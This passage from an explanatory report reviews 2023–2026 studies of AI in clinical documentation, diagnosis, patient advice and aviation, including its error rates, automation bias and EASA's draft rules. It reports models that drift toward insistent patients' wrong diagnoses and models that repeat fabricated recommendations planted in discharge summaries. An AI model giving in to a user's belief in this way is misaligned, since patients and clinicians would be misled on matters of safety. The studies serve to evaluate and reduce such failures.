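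Small and colleagues therefore added a measure of meaning. A second model converts each version of the text into a long list of numbers, and a formula compares the two lists. By this measure, editing changed the meaning of the AI drafts by 2.4% and of the physicians' texts by 4.9%. But the formula compares whole documents, so one missing "no" has little effect on the result. When the UCSF researchers used a similar measure on their discharge summaries, even summaries of two different patients scored as highly similar.

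A count of clinicians' edits to AI drafts combines corrections of errors with many edits that have nothing to do with errors. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians turned long paragraphs into lists, moved a patient's surgical history under the right heading and cut repetition. They also corrected names, drug doses and details of tests, where a single character can change a patient's treatment.

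Yesil recommends comparing the unedited drafts with the final records to see which errors persist. Someone also has to check a sample of both against the original notes, as the researchers in the paediatric trial did, because comparing the drafts with the records can't reveal a mistake that appears in both. This is slow, but it can point to a specific remedy. If wrongly expanded abbreviations are getting through, the hospital could have the model leave ambiguous abbreviations as they are, or highlight each one it expands.

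### Ambient scribes

A doctor can check a discharge summary against the notes behind it, but an ambient scribe's note is often the first written account of a visit. The doctor therefore checks it mainly against memory, and the next reader may have nothing to check it against. Working from speech also adds two sources of error, because the scribe can transcribe a word incorrectly, such as "hypertension" for "hypotension", or attribute a remark to the wrong speaker. A human assistant would ask when unsure, but when a scribe drafts silently, the people in the room cannot correct it until the note appears.

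*For the record*, a 2026 review of this technology in dentistry and medicine, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Simulated consultations show that serious errors can still get through human review, and that omissions are especially hard to spot.

Checking drafts also takes time, and few researchers have measured how much. In one simulation that the review describes, the software needed about a minute to draft a note from a 15-minute consultation. In simulations that did measure editing, clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes on each draft. At that pace, a doctor who saw 20 patients a day would spend an hour and a half editing. The obvious way to save time is to read less carefully, which would look like an improvement to anyone who counted only notes signed or minutes saved.

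Research has begun to move from simulations to ordinary hospital care. Patient Safety Learning's *Effects of an ambient AI scribe used to document patient encounters* (2026) presents a study, published in September 2026, that followed staff from several professions at several hospital sites before and after they began using a scribe. The study assessed documentation time, the quality of notes, and the experience of clinicians and patients. The comparison covers real patients and workloads, but without random assignment it can't fully separate the scribe's effect from other changes over the same months.

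Time and satisfaction also don't measure safety. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta, 2025) separates the rate of errors from their clinical consequences. Pimenta works for Tortus AI, which makes scribes, and so has an interest in the results, but the distinction is sound. Leaving out small talk is harmless however often a scribe does it, but leaving out an allergy even once can harm a patient. Harm from a scribe would also be difficult to trace, because a wrong dose in a signed note looks the same whether a doctor typed it or a program drafted it. An investigator would need the original draft, and ideally the recording, to tell which it was.

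### When a false record misleads the next model

Summary tools also use signed notes as input, so a mistake in one note can feed into the next draft. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, tested how language models handle false statements in their input and published the results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026.

Mount Sinai researchers took real discharge summaries from MIMIC, a research database of hospital records, and inserted one fabricated recommendation into each. In one example, reported in HLTH's *Mount Sinai Study* (2026), the altered summary advised a patient with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to "drink cold milk". The researchers also inserted false medical claims into invented case descriptions and used social media posts that already contained such claims. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* describes more than a million prompts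 given to nine leading models, but the University of Nebraska Medical Center's summary of the published paper reports 3.4 million prompts and 20 models, including some trained specially for medicine.

The models often repeated the false advice as if it were true, though some did this far more often than others. They accepted it more readily in a realistic discharge summary than in a social media conversation, according to Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026). Eyal Klang, who helped lead the study, said current systems "can treat confident medical language as true by default".

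Whether this is a fault depends partly on the task. A tool that summarises a record is supposed to report what is in it, and one that omitted statements that seemed false, without saying so, would be dangerous in another way. "Cold milk" is the correct answer if a doctor asks what the last hospital recommended, but the wrong one if the doctor asks what the patient should do. The safest response to either question would include the recommendation and warn that it looks mistaken. Because the researchers planted the errors, the experiment doesn't show how often real records contain errors like these, but the 16 wrong abbreviations left in the paediatric records show one way that false statements can get into them.

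Doctors spread mistakes through medical records long before language models, by copying old notes into new ones. Copied text is recognisable because it repeats the same phrases and typing errors. A model rewords the mistake, so two notes with a common origin can look like two doctors reaching the same conclusion. The links that NYU added to its drafts would not reveal this, because a doctor who followed one would find a signed note that agreed with the summary. The doctor would have to go back to the first note, or ask the patient, to find out that both were wrong.

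## 2023–2026: Language models that advise clinicians and patients

A summary tool works from notes that staff have already written, but a chatbot usually has only what its user types. Someone who asks whether a headache could come from stress will get a fluent account of stress headaches, even if the pain came on within seconds, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. A doctor would ask how the headache started, but a chatbot may not, and its answer may not show that an important fact was missing. A user's misunderstanding can affect both what they ask and how much of the answer they accept.

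### Physicians with a chatbot

In an early test, access to a language model barely helped physicians. At the end of 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and the rest had only the references. For each case, the physicians listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, their final choice and the next steps. Graders marked the whole answer without knowing who had used GPT-4.

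The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. Scores with GPT-4 could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points worse to 8 points better, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not a large one. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had refined, scored 92%.

The researchers suggested that the physicians might have written poor prompts, clung to their first idea, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. Sánchez points out that the trial tested none of these explanations, which call for different remedies. Training in prompting would help a physician who wrote a poor prompt but not one who read the right answer and rejected it.

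Assistance did help in several other experiments. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians decided how to manage five patient cases. Those with GPT-4 scored significantly higher than those with only conventional resources, but no higher than GPT-4 alone. A treatment plan has many parts, so a model can help even a doctor who already knows the diagnosis by suggesting a part the doctor left out.

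In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 50 physicians watch an actor describe chest pain and answer four multiple-choice questions without advice. The physicians could change each answer after consulting GPT-4. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white man play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman. For two of the questions, everyone saw the same prepared reply from GPT-4, so differences in prompting could not affect the advice. But no group reconsidered its answers without advice, so some of the improvement may have come from thinking again.

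Much of the gain came from one question. Only 12% of the physicians had initially chosen the correct answer, sending the patient to the emergency department, while 62% had chosen an urgent stress test within two or three days. When the researchers put the same case to ChatGPT in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test too. That reply would have supported the wrong answer that most of the physicians had initially chosen.

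*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial in Pakistan, reported the largest benefit. All the participants had received training in AI, including language models. Of the 58 who finished, those who could use a model averaged 71.4%, and those who couldn't averaged 42.6%. The model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it.

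Both groups of physicians in Pakistan received training, so the trial measured the effect of access to a model among trained physicians. It therefore can't show whether training explains why they gained more than the American physicians in 2023, who received no training as part of their trial and gained almost nothing. The Pakistani physicians without a model also scored far below the 74% of their American counterparts, which left more room for improvement, although the cases and scoring may have differed.

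Less experienced physicians may have more to gain from a language model's advice. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) showed 28 physicians at a Chinese hospital ten possible diagnoses from OpenAI's o1 model for patients with rare blood diseases, and then the model's reasoning. The advice significantly improved the accuracy of less experienced physicians but not of specialists. When the model's list omitted the correct disease, physicians often failed to improve, and some did worse than before.

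### Trained physicians and planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial by Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan, tested how trained physicians respond to wrong advice. Between June and August 2025, the researchers recruited 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

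Physicians offered the unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, measured much as in the 2023 trial, and those offered the advice with errors scored 73.3%. The leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. This harm occurred even though consulting ChatGPT was optional. About 70% of participants in each group chose to do so, according to NEJM Clinician.

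These averages understate the effect of a single error, because half of the second group's cases contained none. If the physicians did as well as the other group on those three cases, their average on the altered ones was

2 × 73.3% − 84.9% = 61.7%

That is 23 points below the group with correct advice. The researchers' adjusted difference of 14 points across all six cases implies a drop of 28 points. The second group's scores also varied much more, as one would expect if physicians accepted some errors and caught others.

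Physicians in the trial still accepted wrong advice after 20 hours of training, part of it on judging AI output. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial doesn't show whether the training helped. An untrained group might have accepted more of the errors.

Six cases also cannot show how often such mistakes would happen in a clinic. The researchers made half of the second group's advice wrong, and the result depends heavily on which three errors they chose, because an error that contradicts the patient's blood tests is easier to catch than one that fits them. The patients were fictional, so a physician who doubted the advice could not examine them again or wait for another result. Because no group worked without ChatGPT, the trial cannot show whether partly wrong advice is worse than no advice.

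The same group then tested a warning in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the recommendations for three cases contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests, along with a score and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. The light was based on ratings from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9.

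Unlike general training, a traffic light shows physicians which recommendation to doubt. It works only if the rating models don't make the same mistake as the advising model. Errors that researchers insert by hand may be easy for other models to detect, because the advising model would not normally make them. In a misleading case, all four models could make the same error, and the light would then be green. The trial also introduced both cues together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

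*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports more reassuring evidence from real clinics, though on the different question of whether doctors were adopting the assessments of a chatbot called PreA. The researchers did little better than chance when they tried to distinguish notes from consultations with and without PreA, and they found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They consider this strong evidence that doctors did not copy the chatbot's assessments. But the analysis looked for systematic differences across many notes, so it could easily miss a few cases in which a doctor accepted a dangerous mistake.

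### An assistant that listens

Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, tested an assistant that follows the conversation between doctor and patient, so the doctor does not have to stop and describe the patient, as they would with a chatbot. As they talk, it displays a changing list of possible diagnoses and suggests further questions and examinations. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with difficult simulated patients, whose answers came from GPT-4o. The assistant also used GPT-4o, together with a smaller version of it and a library of clinical guidelines.

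The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. The correct one was among them in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it. They put the correct diagnosis first more often with the assistant, 57% against 47.8%, but this difference could be due to chance. Consultations with the assistant took about 11% longer.

The study's design favored the assistant because the unassisted doctors could not look anything up, whereas the American physicians in 2023 had their usual references. At least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant.

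The researchers also ran the assistant during the unassisted consultations, hidden from the doctors, which let them measure how often doctors would reach its wrong diagnosis by themselves. When its leading suggestion was wrong, 38.8% of unassisted doctors submitted the same diagnosis first, compared with 55.8% of those who could see the suggestion. If the display caused this difference, it led doctors into an error they would otherwise have avoided in about 17 of every 100 such consultations, but the study was too small to establish this. With the display, the odds of sharing the wrong diagnosis could have been anywhere from slightly lower to about five times higher.

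The 38.8% shows that the doctors and the assistant often made the same mistake independently of the display. One likely reason is that they relied on the same conversation. If a doctor never asked about a recent long flight, neither the doctor nor the assistant had that clue to a blood clot in the lung. The assistant's suggested questions could fill such gaps, but only if it suggested the right one and the doctor asked it.

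### Explanations in words

Language models can also justify their advice in sentences, which a physician can check against the patient's symptoms or scans more easily than the coloured heatmaps that image readers produce. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of presenting GPT-4's advice. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without advice, and the other groups each saw the advice in one of the three formats.

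| Format of the advice | GPT-4's leading diagnosis correct | Radiologists' gain over no advice | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. A radiologist can check written steps against the scan. If the reasoning depends on a mass in the left kidney and the scan shows none, the conclusion is suspect.

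The list of five diagnoses did worst, although doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. When GPT-4's top choice was wrong, most radiologists who saw the list gave that diagnosis anyway. They may have assumed that the list came from a careful search and that they only had to pick the most likely item.

But the formats also changed how often GPT-4 was right. The step-by-step version gave the most accurate diagnoses, so radiologists who copied it would have outscored those who copied the list. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. Another analysis, which adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, still favoured it. So some of the 12-point gain probably came from more accurate diagnoses rather than from how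 GPT-4 explained them.

The model also generates the written steps, and they may not match the process that produced its diagnosis. A radiologist can use them to check whether the diagnosis fits the scan, but not to find out how the model reached that diagnosis.

### Members of the public

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested people who, unlike physicians, mostly don't know which facts about a patient matter. In 2024 they recruited 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom and gave each up to two of ten medical scenarios, written as if the participant were the patient. Participants chose one of five actions, ranging from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. One group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the National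 Health Service's. The others talked to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before answering.

Participants who used a model named a relevant condition in about a third of cases. Those who used their own methods had 1.76 times the odds of doing so, which corresponds to slightly under half of cases. Participants with a model were no better at choosing the right level of care than those without one. Across all groups, about 43% of these choices were correct, and people tended to underestimate the urgency.

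When given the full text of each scenario, the models on their own named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. Bean and colleagues searched the conversations and could identify where the answer had been lost.

| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named by the model when given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Mentioned during the conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
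| Named by the participant at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

On average, then, in about 26 of every 100 cases, the model could have given a correct answer but none appeared in the conversation. In at least 34 more, a correct answer appeared in the conversation but not in the participant's final answer.

In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of those 16 participants added symptoms later, either on their own or because the model asked. Some people asked narrow questions, such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited the range of answers they were likely to get.

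Doctors interview patients because patients may not know which symptoms matter. The models often answered a partial description instead of asking for the rest. In two conversations, the model focused on a single term that had little to do with the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia". Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain in very similar terms. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

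The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct, but participants listed only 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. They chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random, as might be expected of people who consulted the model because they didn't know the answer. Two participants said they chose partly because of how human the model seemed, and one of them remarked that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

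Real patients might do better or worse than the experiment's participants. A person in real pain may describe it more fully than someone copying details from a screen, or may be too frightened to describe it well. Participants also risked nothing by being wrong. The models' own choice of care was correct only 56.3% of the time, so better communication alone would not have made their advice on urgency reliable.

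Standard tests would not have predicted these results. The researchers scored the models on medical exam questions about the same conditions and found several cases in which a model answered more than 80% correctly while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded. They also had GPT-4o play the patients in place of the participants. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, but their success on a scenario was unrelated to how well people did on it. A simulated patient probably passes on what it has read more completely than a person does.

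### Patients who have already decided

Some patients supply the facts but press for a particular explanation. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (Zuo, Wan and Wang, 2026) simulated this with 1,273 exam questions. A language model played the patient through three rounds of conversation. In one version, the patient described everything evenly. In the other, the patient favoured a plausible wrong answer throughout and emphasised whatever supported it, but still included the evidence against it. The model under test then chose one of four answers.

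| Model | Correct with a neutral patient | Correct with an insistent patient | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.0% | 25.0% | 39.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3% | 35.5% | 25.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.5% | 47.5% | 22.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0% | 48.5% | 19.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 73.8% | 8.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8% | 65.8% | 7.0 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo ended up no more accurate than random guessing among the four options. Zuo and colleagues also report that, for every model, more than a third of the errors matched the patient's preferred diagnosis. That figure alone is weak evidence that the patient's preference influenced the models, because each question had three wrong options and a model guessing randomly among them would pick the patient's a third of the time. The drop in accuracy is much stronger evidence, since the facts were the same in both versions.

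If a person believes their numb arm comes from sleeping badly, a language model's answer could therefore partly repeat that belief. Anyone who treated the answer as independent support would be counting the same information twice, the mistake that misled radiologists who used AI.

Telling the models to watch for bias, consider every relevant fact or separate facts from opinions helped little. Passing the finished conversation to a second model, OpenAI's o1-mini, which was built for step-by-step reasoning, helped much more. For most models, this raised accuracy with insistent patients by about 10 to 39 points. Zuo and colleagues attribute the gain to separating conversation from diagnosis. But the original models had also made their diagnoses after the conversation ended, from the same complete record, so the gain may have come mainly from o1-mini's better reasoning.

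The size of the effect in ordinary use is uncertain. The simulated patients held their belief unusually firmly, and many real patients would change their minds after a good explanation. Bean and colleagues' results are also a reason not to treat simulated patients as a substitute for people.

### Harmful advice and missing advice

Advice about a patient, unlike the single right answer to an exam question, can include several correct steps and still leave out the most important one. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), updated in 2026, introduced a benchmark that counts both harmful recommendations and dangerous omissions. Its 100 basic cases come from questions that primary care doctors at Stanford sent to specialists, and ten variations of each bring the total to 1,100.

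Physicians rated 4,249 possible actions across the cases on a scale from 1 to 9. Recommending an action rated 1, or leaving out one rated 9, could cause severe harm. The benchmark counted an error as severe only if all three physicians who rated the action agreed. The researchers tested 20 language models and four medical tools that search clinical sources before answering.

In one case, a woman with advanced melanoma had suffered a severe reaction to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and urgently consulting an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised that it was reasonable to go ahead with preventive medicines and a slower infusion. The researchers present Gemini's response as an example of a weaker answer.

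Following a system's advice could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. An incomplete plan, like a discharge summary with missing facts, can look complete.

These percentages don't estimate how many patients AI advice would injure. A program scored the answers and often counted an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor might provide without a reminder. The rates are based on the assumption that a doctor would do exactly what the answer recommended and nothing else. Doing nothing had more potential for harm than following the advice of any language model in the test, which matters where patients wait months for a specialist.

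The same project included a randomised study of 101 American physicians in April 2026. Each wrote plans for six cases, two with conventional resources, two with GPT-5.4, and two with any resources they liked. The main score combined two measures:

*score = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)*

Precision is the share of recommended actions that are appropriate, and coverage is the share of appropriate actions that the plan includes. The benchmark gives more weight to actions with more serious consequences. If all actions counted equally, a plan that recommended four of ten appropriate actions and nothing else would have perfect precision but only 40% coverage, and would score 0.57. Adding four more appropriate actions and one inappropriate one would raise the score to 0.84. A cautious physician can therefore lose many points without recommending anything harmful.

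Physicians with access to GPT-5.4 scored modestly higher than those with conventional resources, but lower than many AI systems working alone. In the cases where the physicians consulted GPT-5.4, they sent it an average of only 1.8 messages, and they left many of its appropriate suggestions out of their plans. The researchers calculated that if the physicians had added every recommendation GPT-5.4 made, their plans would have outscored both their original plans and GPT-5.4's own advice.

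That calculation shows that the physicians and GPT-5.4 each identified things the other had missed. This doesn't mean physicians should accept every suggestion, because the ratings didn't account for cost or the burden on the health system, and a physician may have had good reasons to omit a test that the scoring rewarded. Still, the physicians with GPT-5.4 made too little use of good advice, whereas those in Qazi and colleagues' study, which used planted errors, accepted too much bad advice.

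Having language models review each other's work also improved the plans in some cases, but the gains depended on a strong model making the final revision. A review by a model from another company raised scores by 2.6 points more than a model's review of its own answer did. This supports the idea behind the traffic light, that different models make partly different mistakes.

### Would stronger models solve the problem?

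Most of these experiments used GPT-4 or GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI's later models, GPT-5 and GPT-6, are far more capable. An optimist could argue that the problems seen in these experiments are temporary, because a better model makes fewer errors, notices missing information and doesn't give in to an insistent patient.

Some of the evidence supports this. The more capable models in Zuo and colleagues' simulation lost much less accuracy than the weaker ones, and o1-mini recovered a large part of the loss. On the NOHARM benchmark, systems differed widely in how often their advice could cause severe harm. Physicians gained almost nothing from using GPT-4 in 2023 but gained some benefit from GPT-5.4 in 2026. However, the tasks differed, and GPT-4 had already helped physicians with treatment plans.

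More medical knowledge would have made little difference in the study of the British public. Llama 3 named a relevant condition in 99.2% of cases when it had the full scenario, so a perfect model would have scored less than one percentage point higher. Correct answers were lost in the conversations between users and the model. A newer model could do better in those conversations by asking the questions a doctor would ask and recommending one clear course of action. Bean and colleagues did not test such a model, and they are unsure whether higher benchmark scores will lead to better results with real users.

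The GPT-5.4 study is the best test of the argument among physicians, because it used one of the strongest models then available. Physicians still left good suggestions out of their final plans. A stronger model's remaining mistakes may also be harder to catch, since people who rarely see an error have less reason to check. By the formula for uncaught errors, that would cancel part of the benefit of the model making fewer mistakes.

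Some writers draw the opposite conclusion and see the physician as the problem. If the model alone scores 92% and the physician who uses it scores 76%, removing the physician looks like an improvement. Medical Economics reports an argument that doctors may come to lower the performance of better AI, partly through algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a program's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than people. About 75% of studies on the subject have found this tendency, and it is strongest among highly trained experts.

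The model in these comparisons still relied on people's work, however. In the 2023 trial, doctors had selected and summarised the facts of each case before GPT-4 received them. Goh and colleagues warn against using their result to justify diagnosis without a physician, partly because the trial did not test interviewing patients or collecting data. A patient who consulted a model directly would have to provide those facts. When members of the public did so in Bean and colleagues' study, many left out details that the model needed.

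## 2023–2026: AI in cockpits and air traffic control

Machine learning has entered aviation slowly. An airline can't install a new flight system until a regulator has approved it, whereas anyone can ask a chatbot about a headache. Most of the automation that pilots use in flight still follows fixed rules, and machine-learning systems that would share decisions with a pilot exist mainly as prototypes.

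### Which systems learn

*The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture* (2024) lists speech recognition, passenger support and traffic-flow software among the early AI prototypes, products and services in European aviation. In September 2026 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) told regulators from Asia and the Pacific that AI to assist aircrew and controllers was moving out of research, and that near-term uses would probably be "incremental rather than dramatic" (EASA, 2026).

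| System | Type | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition and traffic-flow software | Mostly machine learning | Early products and prototypes |
| Assistants for startled pilots, diversions and remote control towers | Machine learning | Prototypes for simulator trials |
| AI that operates with little or no human supervision | Machine learning and other AI methods | Proposed, with draft European guidance |
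| Airbus's automatic emergency descent and Garmin's Autoland | Conventional automation | In service |

People often call the systems in the last row AI too. IFATCA's *Air Traffic Management Considerations for Aircraft Autonomous Emergency Systems* (2026), a paper for the international federation of controllers' associations, lists AI among the technologies these systems use. But The Air Current, a trade publication, describes Autoland as deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always produce the same behavior. Engineers can verify such a system by checking it against its design, but that check is not enough for a learned system.

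Language models are further from use in the cockpit. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025), from the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL, treats the European Union's AI Act as ruling them out of safety-critical systems because they can invent facts. The Act is less strict than that. It doesn't ban language models by name, but its requirements for high-risk systems are hard to meet with a program that invents facts. EASA included language models among the emerging technologies for discussion at its AI conference in September 2026.

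### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies AI by how it shares work and authority with people. Its guidance introduced human-AI teaming as Level 2 (EASA, 2024), and *Human-AI Teaming* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025) set out the subdivisions. The examples in the last column are invented.

| Level | What the AI does | If a storm closes the destination airport |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Processes information without a direct user or a link to a decision | Software sorts weather data in the background |
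| 1A: augmentation | Adds to what a person can perceive | The display highlights the storm |
| 1B: assistance | Helps a person choose | The display ranks three other airports |
| 2A: cooperation | Carries out tasks towards the person's goal | The pilot picks an airport, and the system plans the route |
| 2B: collaboration | Takes initiative and negotiates | The system suggests an airport and revises its plan when the pilot objects |
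| 3A: advanced automation | Decides and acts, but a person can override it | The system diverts the aircraft unless the pilot stops it |
| 3B: advanced automation | Decides and acts without the possibility of an override | The system diverts the aircraft, and the pilot cannot stop it |

According to *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, AI departs from today's cockpit automation at level 2B. At level 2A, the pilot sets the goal and can judge the result against it, but at 2B the pilot also has to understand what the system is trying to achieve. If the system recommends a distant airport because passengers can catch connecting flights there, a pilot who is thinking only about fuel may conclude that the nearer airports are unsafe.

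A higher level doesn't necessarily mean greater danger. A Level 1B assistant that ranks an unsuitable airport first can cause an accident if a busy pilot accepts it. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says it would also adjust its requirements to how much a system could affect safety.

### The European proposals

EASA published its first draft rules for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, in November 2025. According to EASA, the proposal responds to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements include human oversight, and under the Act, the people overseeing a system should be aware of automation bias.

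The September 2026 account explains the framework behind the proposal. Users should have enough information to understand the system's purpose, assumptions, limits and outputs. The amount of explanation should suit the situation, since a pilot in an emergency cannot read as much as an engineer reviewing a flight. EASA accepts that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". People need a workable role, with training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover when it fails.

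According to the drone website 120magl, one of the proposed specifications, DS.AI.170, would require explanations during operation, a shared awareness of the situation, flexible division of tasks and ways to manage errors. In slides from November 2025, EASA also moved over-reliance on AI into its human factors requirements. This is sensible because the experiments on automation bias suggest that design affects over-reliance at least as much as users' good intentions do.

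EASA suggests that an AI tool may not need formal qualification if its outputs are "fully and independently verified". This principle will be hard to apply. The many checks in the Septra case were not independent, and a radiologist who has already seen an AI's answer is not independent either. A regulator would need to ask what information the checker uses and whether the checker forms a view before seeing the AI's output.

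In June 2026 EASA released a third version of its guidance, with comments open until 12 August. This version extends the guidance to Level 3, where the person responsible may be somewhere else or absent, and to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error (EASA, 2026). It is meant for companies and regulators and is not law.

The first proposal also needs a second one to connect it to existing aviation law. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that EASA would issue the second proposal in 2026. EASA's terms of reference for the work list the regulations on aircrew, controllers' licences, air traffic services and aerodromes, among others. The second proposal was not among the recent documents EASA described to the Asian and Pacific regulators in September 2026. Until it is in force, the general specifications on explanation and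 oversight will have no direct link to the rules that pilots and controllers work under.

EASA offered those regulators questions to put to a company, rather than asking them to copy its rules. The questions included what the system should not be used for and whether the human role is realistic "in normal and abnormal operations". Boeing would have struggled to answer the second question about the 737 MAX, because it had tested pilots' responses without the alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

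The United States has relied more on its existing certification process. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance calls for gradual introduction, starting with lower-risk uses, and separates systems that stop learning before entering service from those that keep learning. It also warns against treating AI as a person, whereas EASA has built a level around human-AI teaming. In practice, the two agencies may ask for much of the same evidence, because an American applicant who calls a system a tool still has to show what the pilot will do when the system is wrong.

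### Checking a readback with speech recognition

Speech recognition could help controllers catch a pilot's mishearing. Controllers are supposed to listen as the pilot reads back each instruction, but they may already be planning the next one. Software can compare every readback with the original instruction.

In an invented example, a controller tells Alpine 417 to descend to flight level 110, about 11,000 feet. The pilot hears "one hundred" and replies, "Descend flight level one hundred, Alpine four one seven." Another aircraft is flying level at 10,000 feet.

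The software first turns each recording into words. It then identifies the call sign, which it can check against the aircraft on the radar screen, and picks out the instruction, the number and the unit:

| | Controller | Pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Call sign | Alpine 417 | Alpine 417 |
| Instruction | Descend | Descend |
| Value | 110 | 100 |
| Unit | Flight level | Flight level |

Three of the four entries match, and the software alerts the controller to the fourth. Comparing the exact words would work badly because pilots can correctly repeat an instruction in different words. For example, "one zero zero" and "one hundred" both become 100 in the table. The software also has to recognise an incomplete readback, such as "down to one hundred", and determine whether the missing call sign matters.

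Call signs matter most when two aircraft on the same frequency have similar ones. If Alpine 471 answers an instruction to descend meant for Alpine 417 and repeats the right altitude, a program that compares only the altitudes will find no error, and the wrong aircraft will descend.

The recogniser also makes mistakes, and it has to process both transmissions in an exchange correctly. If it correctly extracts everything from a share *a* of transmissions, and its errors are independent, it gets both right in *a*² of exchanges. At 97% accuracy, that is about 94% of exchanges. In the other 6% or so, it would misread at least one transmission, which would usually look like a disagreement between controller and pilot.

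If pilots made an error in 10 of 1,000 readbacks and the software caught 9, it would also raise about 58 false alarms on the 990 correct readbacks. Only 13% of its alerts would be true, much like the sepsis alerts at Michigan. A controller who gives 200 instructions an hour would get a false alarm about every five minutes. For true alerts to equal false ones, the software would need to extract about 99.5% of transmissions correctly. These rates are hypothetical, but they show why most alerts may be false even when a recogniser seems accurate on single transmissions.

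A controller can check an alert in a few seconds by asking the pilot to confirm the altitude, and a missed error could lead to a collision. A fairly high false-alarm rate may therefore be acceptable under the rule for when to examine an alert. But each check takes up time on a shared radio frequency, and frequent false alarms could cause alert fatigue.

A recogniser can reduce false alarms by using context to guess unclear words, for instance by favouring altitudes that make sense for that aircraft, but this can make the software less safe. If it gives more weight to 110 because the controller has just said it, it may transcribe a pilot's indistinct "one hundred" as "one one zero". The transcript would then match the instruction and hide the error the software was meant to find. The part of the program that transcribes the pilot should therefore not use the controller's instruction as context.

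Even a perfect comparison of the controller's instruction with the pilot's readback would miss some dangerous errors. In the near miss over Japan in 2001, the controller gave an instruction to the wrong flight, so the pilots' correct readback would have raised no alert. A pilot can also repeat flight level 110 correctly and then select 100 on the autopilot. Many aircraft now transmit the selected altitude to controllers, so a separate check could catch that error.

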